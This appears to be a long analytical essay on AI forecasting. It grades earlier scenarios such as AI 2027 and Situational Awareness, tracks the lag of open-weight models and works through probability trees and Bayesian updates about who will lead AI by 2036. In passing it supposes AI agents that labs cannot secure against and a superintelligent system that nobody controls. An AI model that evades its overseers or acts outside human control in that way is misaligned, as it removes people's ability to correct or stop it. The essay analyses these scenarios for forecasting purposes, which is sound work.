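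The best argument against publishing the weights is that it can't be undone. If researchers found a dangerous goal in the weights a week after release, copies would already be running all over the world. The risk of misuse also grows with the number of groups that can run the system. If 1,000 groups could run it and each independently had a 0.1 percent chance per year of using it for mass murder, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

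Supporters can answer that defenders would have the same system and far more computing power. That answer is good for hacking, where defenders can fix software quickly, but weaker for engineered diseases, because slow experiments would still delay new drugs.

Publishing a superintelligence's weights would also spread power less evenly than the number of downloads suggests. The system might need hardware that only large companies and governments own, and an owner with 100,000 servers could run far more copies than one with ten. Open weights would then help China catch up with the US more than they would help ordinary people keep either government in check. Several competing providers, with outside inspectors examining their models, could offer much of the same protection against a monopoly and still be able to shut down a dangerous system. But users would have to trust those providers, and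 the governments with authority over them, not to act together.

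## Testing earlier forecasts against events

Several detailed forecasts published between 2024 and 2026 made predictions for dates that have now passed. Checking these predictions shows which kinds tend to be accurate, and so how much to trust similar predictions about 2036.

### How to grade a scenario

A grader should list the scenario's dated claims before looking up what happened, because matches are easier to remember than misses, and then score each claim. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a review of a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, gives claims 0 to 2 points for correctness. It also rates their difficulty from 1, for claims that were already generally known, to 5, for prescient claims with no trend to support them. Without the difficulty rating, a forecaster could score well by making only obvious claims.

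The grader should also separate errors about speed from errors about direction. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that the first AI company would be worth $500 billion by June of that year. OpenAI reached that value by October. The prediction was right about direction, but the change took about six months from publication instead of two.

If a whole scenario seems to be running at a steady pace, its later dates can be stretched to match:

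new date = publication date + (predicted date − publication date) / pace

If progress runs at 65 percent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, an event it expected at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. If an event shows no sign of happening by its predicted date, adjusted for the slower pace, the scenario was probably wrong about more than speed.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

The scenario follows a fictional US lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. AI agents are unreliable in 2025, but by early 2026 they help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster. In mid-2026, China's leaders start to nationalise AI research and send over 80 percent of new chips to one enormous site. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and by the end of that year AI is better than people at everything. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

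This table lists scores for some of the claims whose target dates have passed. The scores are judgments, and another grader could reasonably change many of them by a point.

| Claim | What happened | Correctness (0–2) | Difficulty (1–5) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The leading lab's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | 2 | 3 | None |
| AI transforms coding by early 2026 | Coding agents became very popular | 2 | 3 | None |
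| The best Chinese lab is six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on the ECI | 2 | 3 | None |
| Other US labs are 3–9 months behind the leader in late 2025 | 0–2 months | 1 | 3 | Size |
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, is 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5%, then 81% by the end of the year | 0 | 3 | Speed |
| China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it | 0 | 5 | Probably direction |

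The self-assessment gave little credit for easy claims. It noted, for example, that labs were already training models to follow a written specification when the scenario came out.

### From 65 percent to 70–90 percent

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised that estimate to 70–90 percent.

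The February result depended on how the authors averaged the claims. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while treating all 15 claims equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Seven of the 15 claims were about compute, which was mostly on pace, so the authors sensibly averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result, although this made their forecast look worse.

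The August increase is harder to interpret because the list of claims had changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* removed the mid-2025 benchmark claims and the late-2025 compute claims. Removing the benchmark claims, where progress had been slow, would raise the average, and removing the compute claims would probably lower it. The update also began scoring uplift inside the labs separately from uplift with public models. Part of the increase may therefore come from the new list rather than from faster progress.

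The *AI 2027* team also found an error in the graph of coding time horizons it shared with the forecast. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph. A grader should use 0.66, because readers saw the graph.

Uplift, meaning AI's contribution to progress, was the scenario's slowest measure in February, with a score of 17 percent. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author explained that uplift can't be observed directly, and that the score was so low mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate for April 2025, the scenario's starting point. In November, nine months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's study of Anthropic to put uplift five months ahead of the scenario. After such a large change, a steady pace is a poor assumption for stretching the scenario's dates beyond the next year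 or so, especially since its main claim is that progress will accelerate.

### China, security and public attention

The scenario's figures for China have held up well. It forecast that China would have 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its authors still considered that reasonable in August.

AI 2027's account of Chinese politics has not held up. It predicted that by mid-2026 almost half of China's AI compute would be working for a collective led by DeepCent. Its authors conceded that they would probably have heard if Beijing had consolidated the country's AI projects. If events are moving at 75 percent of the predicted pace, nationalisation would come in December 2026, and at 65 percent it would come in March 2027. But Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are still separate competitors, so the prediction increasingly looks wrong rather than late.

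*AI 2027* also described OpenBrain as secure against organised criminals and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. In August, its authors judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI met that standard, because neither was secure against its own AI agents.

They called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they thought AI had obviously become a much bigger public issue. The survey may well have been a poor measure, but the score should still stand, because forecasters who can replace a measure after seeing the result can make almost any wrong forecast look correct.

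### The missing open-weight models

The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …* criticizes *AI 2027* for leaving out open-weight models, which anyone can download. It argues that such models give many more people dangerous abilities, and that the danger could grow if the leading labs slow down. In February 2028, one of the scenario's AIs can design an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open-weight models were a year behind, anyone could have that ability by early 2029, but the scenario doesn't mention this.

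AI 2027 does include open models, so the claim that they are completely absent is slightly too strong. In the scenario's early 2026, several public models, one of them open-weight, match or beat OpenBrain's previous public model. This was a good prediction, since the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2026, when GPT-5 was less than six months old.

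Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a year's delay would make open models irrelevant during an intelligence explosion. He thought that if terrorists used an open model to build a weapon, an army of superintelligences would probably find them first or know how to limit the damage, but he was not confident about this. He also said the team had very little space.

His reply depends on a very fast takeoff. If AI improves more slowly, a model a few months behind the leader can matter for years, as open-weight models did in 2026. The omission makes *AI 2027* little help in judging whether open-weight models will reach near parity by 2036, though it doesn't make the scenario's other claims wrong.

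### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave AI a 50 percent chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved both forecasters' dates about a year and a half earlier.

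| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers exaggerated the change in 2025 by comparing the new medians with 2027, the year the authors had considered most likely, instead of with their previous medians, which were later than 2027. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Press reports also wrongly presented 2027 as a confident prediction, although the scenario said that events in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

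The April 2026 revision relied partly on data and partly on impressions. After seeing new measurements, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long it takes for the length of coding tasks AI can complete to double, from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If ten doublings had remained under the old assumptions (an invented figure), the wait would have been 55 months. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, and the remaining 8.4 take about 34 months at the faster rate. In this example, two modest changes bring the forecast forward by almost two years.

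A forecaster who has fully used the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Kokotajlo's dates moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, a series of seven would change direction at most once only 11 percent of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence that he reacts too slowly to news.

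But a shift of a year or two in the median is small compared with Lifland's uncertainty. In August, his 80 percent range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a median of January 2030. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030, so similar shifts are more of a problem for his forecast.

Forecasters also can't test an old prediction against their current opinion, which can change before the predicted date arrives. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's December 2028. In August 2026, he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate. Three months later, with both dates still in the future, he expected AI to take over all AI research in 2027, which would make the model's date the more accurate one.

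### A more cautious forecast

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked on the *AI 2027* timelines but disagreed with its partners. It expected superhuman coders in 2032, citing research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. It moved that forecast to 2031 in its April 2026 *AI 2027 Update*.

FutureSearch was struck by how much of the scenario seemed to have come true. In the scenario, OpenBrain's model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, which is similar to how Anthropic described Mythos Preview. Both companies keep a dangerous model from the public. The US military also works with the leading lab in the scenario, and Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025.

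Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety lose influence inside a lab in 2027. FutureSearch compares this to February 2026, when the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's demands. A judge later blocked the designation. In both cases, safety becomes a question of loyalty, but a grader working from a list of claims would probably not give the forecast full marks.

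FutureSearch acknowledged that it couldn't measure how many details were right or how close they were. It also noticed that China had done little of what the scenario described, and took this as evidence against a major role for China. Kimi K3 appeared three months later, so that conclusion was premature, at least for model development.

FutureSearch correctly predicted government friction. The most visible example came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline. FutureSearch had forecast a later date, 2031, because it expected friction to slow AI development, but it is less clear that this happened. By November, the 2031 forecast was well outside the consensus among FutureSearch's former partners, though it is too early to judge whether it was right.

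### *Situational Awareness* and the gap that didn't widen

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected US labs to pull far ahead. He argued in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* that open models performed well because researchers had published the basic methods, but that leading labs had since stopped publishing. He predicted "far more divergence" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models within a couple of years.

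*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (June 2026) graded eight predictions from the essay *Situational Awareness*. It rated three as on track, including the growth in AI investment, which had been faster than the essay predicted. Two were still open, and two were too early to grade. It marked one wrong, the prediction about open models, because DeepSeek and Qwen models were only three to six months behind.

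The scorecard summarises the prediction as "open source fades", which goes further than Aschenbrenner's own words. On a narrower reading, he was right that the very best models would stay closed. But he also predicted more divergence, and the gaps narrowed instead, including between US labs, which were at most two months apart in late 2025.

He did qualify his forecast by saying that US labs would be far ahead unless they leaked their algorithmic secrets, and he expected key secrets to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. This makes the forecast hard to disprove, because a wide gap would confirm it and a narrow one could be blamed on leaks. The scorecard argues that if others can cheaply distil a frontier model, the labs never had the lasting advantage he described. That seems right, particularly since rivals also reproduced reasoning models within months by working out the methods themselves.

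The scorecard is easier to trust because it includes, in advance, what would change the grade. The grade would return to "open" if the lag grew past about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

### The line that reached zero

In June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to the open-weight lag on Artificial Analysis's main index. The line, when extended, reached zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

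The line did better on its own index than this suggests. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, only one closed model scored higher, by 3 points. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version, 60 percent of which uses private questions or answers. On the new version, the same two models were 12 points apart. Raschka used yet another index, so nobody can grade the forecast exactly as it was made. The fallback rules for Question B are meant to prevent this problem.

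Dborin did not believe the falling line's forecast of zero months, and published it to show how much such forecasts depend on the benchmark. Compared with Raschka's figure of three months, that forecast was three months too low, and Dborin's flat average across 18 benchmarks was about two months too high. The average was slightly closer, but the difference is too small to prove much.

The falling line was also implausible beyond December 3, because it implied that open models would take the lead and then pull further ahead. The trend could show open-weight developers catching up, but it gave no reason to expect them to overtake. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI increased their lead by releasing stronger models.

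### Plateau and Big AI in 2026

Grading the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios against events shows which storyline is closer to what has happened, but it doesn't measure the Centre's forecasting skill, because the Centre gave them no probabilities.

| Scenario | Claim about 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau | Coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-year | Right |
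| Plateau | Funding dries up | Wrong: four US companies' capital spending rose 84% in a year |
| Plateau | Progress has largely levelled off by late in the year | Wrong: it sped up |
| Plateau | The idea of a US–China AI arms race has largely faded | Wrong |
| Big AI | The leading US open-weight company keeps its best model closed | Right, if that company is Meta |
| Big AI | The White House starts drafting limits on powerful open-weight models | No sign of it |
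| Big AI | Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027 | Almost certainly wrong |

Plateau's central claim is wrong. Plateau also claims that the largest public models would use well over 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, but this cannot be checked because labs keep their training compute secret.

Big AI has done better. It described a few US companies competing closely and using their own agents to speed up research, but it wrongly assumed that a shortage of chips would hold Chinese developers back and that investors and officials would close off open models. In August, Cloutier and colleagues called the previous two months a breakout period for open models, and judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Big AI and *Situational Awareness* both expected the US lead in resources to become a wide lead in models, but the lead in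 models has so far been much harder to predict than the lead in resources.

### Using old forecasts to make new ones

Trends in spending and compute have been the most reliable basis for forecasts one or two years ahead, but over ten years an error in a single growth rate can ruin the result. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of an older forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Her assumptions about spending and the price of computation were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, an estimate based mainly on one paper about a fairly easy task. The real figure was 200 percent, according to the review. Over ten years, 30 percent annual growth gives a 14-fold improvement, while 200 percent gives about a 59,000-fold improvement. Anyone extending a trend to 2036 should find the growth rate that matters most and try several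 values for it.

Political forecasts have been less accurate. *AI 2027* was wrong about nationalisation in China, and Big AI predicted limits on open models that the White House has not proposed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* likewise finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. A few officials can reverse a policy in a week, while a data center takes years to build, so forecasts that depend on a particular government decision need wider ranges than forecasts of chip supply.

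Forecasters' errors on one measure also reveal little about their errors on others. In a 2025 survey, forecasters expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* adds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Disappointing scores should therefore lead those people to revise their dates more than others do.

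In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones provide specific hypotheses to examine. For example, *AI 2027* forecast Chinese centralisation, so readers could notice by August 2026 that it wasn't happening.

Readers should also check which claims support the author's interests. By the time *Situational Awareness* appeared, Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). An interest in the outcome doesn't make a forecast wrong, and he was right about the investment boom. But his security proposals depended most on the claim he got wrong, that secrecy would keep US labs far ahead. Someone who doesn't share the author's aims should check claims like that separately.

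The AI Futures Project has been unusually open about grading its forecast, publishing its misses and a spreadsheet of its scores, but it still chose the measures, the averages and the claims to drop. FutureSearch isn't a fully independent judge either, since it worked on the original forecast. Forecasters can best guard against bias by publishing the list of claims and the scoring rule with the forecast, then letting someone else grade it.

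## Assigning and revising probabilities

To assign probabilities to the six cells, a forecaster can first estimate the chance of superintelligence, then estimate each leader's chance in a world with superintelligence and in a world without it. Multiplying the chance of each world by a leader's chance in that world gives the probability of each cell. Adding the cells for each leader gives that leader's overall chance.

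### The probability tree

For any leader *L*, the calculation is

P(*L*) = P(ASI) × P(*L* | ASI) + P(no ASI) × P(*L* | no ASI)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(*L* | ASI) is the chance that *L* leads if superintelligence exists.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2036 is 60 percent. If it arrives, US labs have a 65 percent chance of leading, open-weight models 15 percent and another holder 20 percent. If it doesn't, the chances are 40, 45 and 15 percent, respectively.

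| | US labs | Open-weight models | Another holder | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Superintelligence** | 39% | 9% | 12% | 60% |
| **No superintelligence** | 16% | 18% | 6% | 40% |
| **Total** | 55% | 27% | 18% | 100% |

If the chance of superintelligence is only 30 percent and the other inputs stay the same, the totals become 47.5 percent for US labs, 36 percent for open-weight models and 16.5 percent for another holder. US labs are still the most likely leader. With these inputs, open-weight models would overtake them only if the chance of superintelligence fell below 9 percent.

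If superintelligence is given a 60 percent chance, the most likely combination is a US lab leading with superintelligence, but at 30 percent it is open-weight parity without superintelligence, which has a 31.5 percent chance. Two people who agree that US labs will probably lead can therefore still expect very different outcomes.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. When one leader's chance changes, the other two split the remaining probability in their original proportions.

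| Input | Range tried | US labs' total | Open-weight total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of superintelligence | 20% to 90% | 45% to 63% | 39% to 18% |
| US labs lead, given superintelligence | 45% to 85% | 43% to 67% | 32% to 22% |
| Open-weight parity, given superintelligence | 5% to 30% | 60% to 48% | 21% to 36% |
| Open-weight parity, without superintelligence | 20% to 70% | 62% to 48% | 17% to 37% |

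The total for US labs depends most on the chance that they would lead if superintelligence arrived. A 10-point change in that chance moves their total by 6 points, while a 10-point change in the chance of superintelligence moves it by 2.5. The open-weight total depends most on the chance of superintelligence and the chance of parity without superintelligence.

The evidence is thinnest on who would lead if superintelligence arrived, because nothing like it has happened before. The 15 percent for open-weight parity in that case looks too high, because a follower would have to stay very close to the leader during a fast takeoff. Cutting it to 5 percent lowers the open-weight total from 27 to 21 percent.

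"Another holder" covers several very different outcomes, so it is better to estimate them separately. The 20 percent might be 5 percent for a Chinese lab with a closed model, 7 percent for a government that has taken over a US lab, and 8 percent for a system that nobody controls. Better information about Chinese chips would change the estimate for a Chinese lab a lot, but the estimate for an uncontrolled system very little.

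### Estimates of when superintelligence arrives

Forecasters can take the chance of superintelligence from trends, models, expert panels or forecasting sites, but the results are far apart.

The best-documented panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. It includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would do so by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050.

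Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, which is approximate because the two figures are medians of separate answers. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals at most tasks in every largely non-physical occupation. That is easier than passing the test for Question A, so the panel's chance of superintelligence by 2036 is probably well below 20 percent. It could still be higher, because the survey counts only systems that are on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, while Question A can count a private system of any cost.

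Forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, imply much earlier dates. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is a question on the site about the time from "weak" AGI, a lower level of general ability, to the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025, the estimate was 32.6 months. On a separate question, forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027. Adding the two gives June 2030, but nobody made that forecast. Medians don't add exactly, and 332 people had answered one question compared with about 1,700 for the other. Forecasts of the time to a superintelligent "oracle" ranged from 5 to 159 months, and the top of that range would put its arrival in late 2040.

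The AI Futures Project's forecasters have the most aggressive timeline and now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives within about a year. The model assumes better software alone can sustain the acceleration, so anyone using its date has to multiply the probability it gives that date by the chance that this assumption is true.

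The panel's survey predates METR's study of Anthropic and the autumn's mathematical proofs, and the panel has underestimated progress before. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on a set of hard coding problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after that survey closed, though the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. In the spring survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Before that survey closed, Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours.

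Forecasters on Metaculus have made larger errors about mathematics. In November 2025, a forecast from 21 people put the solution of the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059, 33 years later than the AI-assisted proof. These misses are a reason to raise the panel's figure, though errors about coding and mathematics are weaker evidence about the harder-to-judge work in Question A. Forecasters have also sometimes been too optimistic, as they were about SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

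A median can also hide deep disagreement. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers 339 experts and attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to differences between people. If half of a group says 10 percent and the other half says 80 percent, it matters which half has been more accurate on resolved questions.

A forecaster can combine the sources by taking a weighted average. Suppose the forecaster reads the panel as implying a 15 percent chance of superintelligence by 2036, Metaculus 60 percent and the AI Futures Project 85 percent. These readings are invented, since none of the three asked exactly this question. Giving the panel half the weight and the others a quarter each produces 44 percent. Giving the AI Futures Project half and the others a quarter each produces 61 percent. The choice of weights therefore matters as much as many of the technical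 arguments, and a forecaster should publish the weights with the result.

### What surveys say about leadership

In spring 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations asked 362 people with knowledge of foreign policy, AI or related fields how widely the ability to build frontier AI would have spread by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* that 46 percent expected two or three actors to have it, and 54 percent expected it to reach dozens of states and other actors.

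Both figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities for Question B. The two or three actors could include a Chinese lab. A world with open-weight parity could also count as concentrated in this survey, because people who can download a model can't necessarily build one.

Only 10 percent of respondents gave answers near the middle of the scale, although several companies in two countries were already near the frontier. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents had incompatible views of the technology. Some expected more computing power to keep improving models, which would keep frontier development expensive. Others expected breakthroughs that would make frontier models smaller and cheaper.

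The majority expecting diffusion also depended on age. Concentration was expected by 32 percent of respondents aged 65 and over, compared with about 57 percent of those aged 35 to 64. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America.

The historical record is more useful than this survey for estimating the probability of Chinese leadership. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has never been shorter than four months. This supports a low initial probability that a Chinese lab will take the lead soon, but it is weaker evidence about who will lead in 2036.

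### What markets measure

A prediction-market contract typically pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 percent. The event can be very narrow. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that on November 24, prices on the prediction market Polymarket implied a 97.25 percent chance that Google would have the best model at the end of the month. "Best" meant first place on Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by users' choices between pairs of answers. Gemini 4 Carbon led that leaderboard, while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores.

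The contracts' terms also differ between markets. Polymarket's contract covers any eligible model from a company, whereas each Kalshi contract names one model. In September, Anthropic won on Polymarket, but every model contract on Kalshi lost because the winning model wasn't listed.

商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) compares another Kalshi market with an eight-member expert panel. In August, traders were paying nearly 60 cents for a contract on Anthropic leading a coding leaderboard at the end of the year. The panel's median estimates were 35 percent for Anthropic and 36.7 percent for OpenAI. The panel also gave 9.5 percent to companies not covered by the market's nine contracts. One of them, Abacus.AI, was in fifth place with a modified version of Kimi K3, so an open-weight model could win without any contract paying out.

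Prices can also move quickly. In mid-June, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* had Anthropic at 67 percent and Google at 15 percent, with less than $12,000 traded. Google won the monthly market in October and was the overwhelming favourite for November. These markets can help establish who leads today, but they are of little use for forecasting 2036.

### Forecasts of the open-closed gap

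Several forecasts address open-weight models more directly. Sentinel, a forecasting group, predicted when open-weight and Chinese models would reach particular levels. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) is an AI-generated forecast. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced* is a market with only two traders.

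| Source | Question | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel, April 2026 | When will an open-weight model match Claude Mythos? | December 15, 2026 on average; range from May 2026 to May 2028 |
| Sentinel, later in 2026 | Will a Chinese model score 160 on the ECI by March 2027? | 73% |
| FutureSearch, mid-2026 | Will an open-weight model be ranked first on at least a quarter of days in 2027? | 13% |
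| Manifold | How far behind will open-weight models be in 2027? | 50% chance of more than six months; 28% chance of two months or less |

Sentinel's average forecast date in December is compatible with its 73 percent probability by the following March. The probability can be above 50 percent because it covers three more months. The average date looks good so far, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached roughly that level on Raschka's index by early November.

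Manifold's expected lag was 9.3 months, although the chance of a lag above six months was only 50 percent. A few very long possible lags raise the average. The chance of a very short lag is more relevant to Question B, but Manifold's figure of 28 percent is unreliable because the market had only two traders.

FutureSearch's 13 percent is for a harder event than near parity, because a model 3 points behind would satisfy Question B without ever ranking first. The forecast also predates Kimi K3. Using a leading model doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because quality also depends heavily on the software around the model, such as its search tools. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from Metaculus, found that good software improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

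### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule says how far a probability should move when evidence arrives. Its simplest form uses odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not the hypothesis)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within a year. An outside study then finds that AI is greatly speeding up a lab's research. The forecaster thinks such a finding had a 40 percent chance if a fast takeoff is coming and a 10 percent chance otherwise.

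The evidence is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A prior probability of 30 percent is equivalent to odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by four gives 12 to 7, or 63 percent. If the evidence is weaker than it looks and the ratio is only two, the odds become 6 to 7, or 46 percent.

A little doubt about the study is enough to halve the ratio. Suppose there is a one-in-six chance that it would have found a large speedup regardless of whether a fast takeoff was under way, for example because its benchmarks were flawed. The probability of the finding is then 50 percent with a fast takeoff and 25 percent without one. METR's study leaves room for such doubt because it contains redactions and the speedup was smaller across all developers' models.

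The forecaster should also decide beforehand what to do if the study finds nothing. With the original numbers, a negative result should lower the estimate from 30 percent to 22 percent. People who raise their estimates after a dramatic result but ignore uneventful ones will end up too confident.

To carry the update into the tree, suppose superintelligence by 2036 has a 95 percent chance if a fast takeoff is coming and a 45 percent chance otherwise. With the original 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff, this gives the 60 percent chance of superintelligence used in the tree. That chance rises to 68 percent after the weaker update and 77 percent after the stronger one. US labs' total rises only from 55 percent to 57 or 59 percent, respectively.

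That last step keeps each leader's chances fixed, which may be wrong. If a fast takeoff becomes more likely, the forecaster should also lower the chance of open-weight parity with superintelligence.

Bayes' rule can also show how strong someone considered new evidence, given their estimates before and after it. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives Daniel Kokotajlo's August estimate for TED-AI by the end of 2027 as 23 percent. In November, the project's forecasters gave 35 to 65 percent. Someone who moved from 23 percent to that range would have given everything learned in between a combined likelihood ratio of 1.8 to 6.2. The comparison is rough because the November forecasts are conditional on no deliberate slowdown.

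A forecaster can use the same rule to decide how much to trust a model. Under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, the speedup that METR's study implied had less than a 4 percent chance. If a forecaster had put 80 percent of their trust in that model and 20 percent in alternatives under which the speedup had a 30 percent chance, applying the rule after the study would lower their trust in the model to about 35 percent.

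### The conjunction fallacy

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about a fictional woman called Linda. They described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second option, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

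This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman found it among professional forecasters too. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its event was a special case of the first group's.

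It is easy to make the same error with detailed AI scenarios. "A US lab automates its research in 2028, builds superintelligence in 2029 and keeps the weights secret" can't be more likely than "a US lab has superintelligence by 2036". In the tree, no cell can have a higher probability than its row or column. Similarly, if the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts had otherwise identical terms, a contract on Gemini 4 Carbon should never cost more than one on Google.

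### Treating linked events as independent

In May, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31* listed seven Chinese companies with chances of 7 to 15 percent each of reaching first place on Arena. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one company would succeed would be 52 percent. But the companies face the same chip shortage and the same US competitors, so one very strong American model could keep all of them out of first place.

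The prices were also unreliable. Nobody had traded the Alibaba contract, which stood at 9 percent, and traders had spent only $82 on Z.ai's. Combining many small prices from thin markets can produce a large number with almost no evidence behind it.

The opposite mistake is to multiply the probabilities of several conditions as though meeting one gave no information about the next. FutureSearch's forecast required an open-weight model to reach first place, which it gave a 35 to 45 percent chance, and then to hold that place for 91 days in total. Its final figure of 13 percent implies about a one-in-three chance that a model that reaches first place will hold it that long. This conditional probability is the right kind of number to use, because a model good enough to reach first place has a much better chance of staying there than an average open-weight model does.

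Someone could make the same error in the tree by applying each leader's overall chance to both rows. Open-weight models would then have a 27 percent chance with or without superintelligence, and the chance of superintelligence with open-weight parity would be 16 percent instead of 9.

### Counting one source twice

A forecaster who reads METR's study, a forecast based on it, and a news article about that forecast still has evidence from only one study. Treating each as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of four would multiply the odds by 64 and raise a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff to 96 percent. Counting the study once would raise it to 63 percent. The AI Futures Project's analysis adds some new calculations, so it deserves some additional weight, but far less than a second independent study would.

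Repeated observations can also be double-counted. Google or Anthropic won Polymarket's monthly contest in each of the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026. These results are closer to three pieces of evidence for continued US leadership than 15, because first place passed between the two companies only twice. It helps to write down the original data behind each source before assigning any ratios.

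### Signs to watch

The thresholds below are judgments, but setting them now makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later. A sign that crosses its threshold should prompt a new estimate of the probabilities, but it doesn't settle which outcome will occur.

| Sign | Threshold | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
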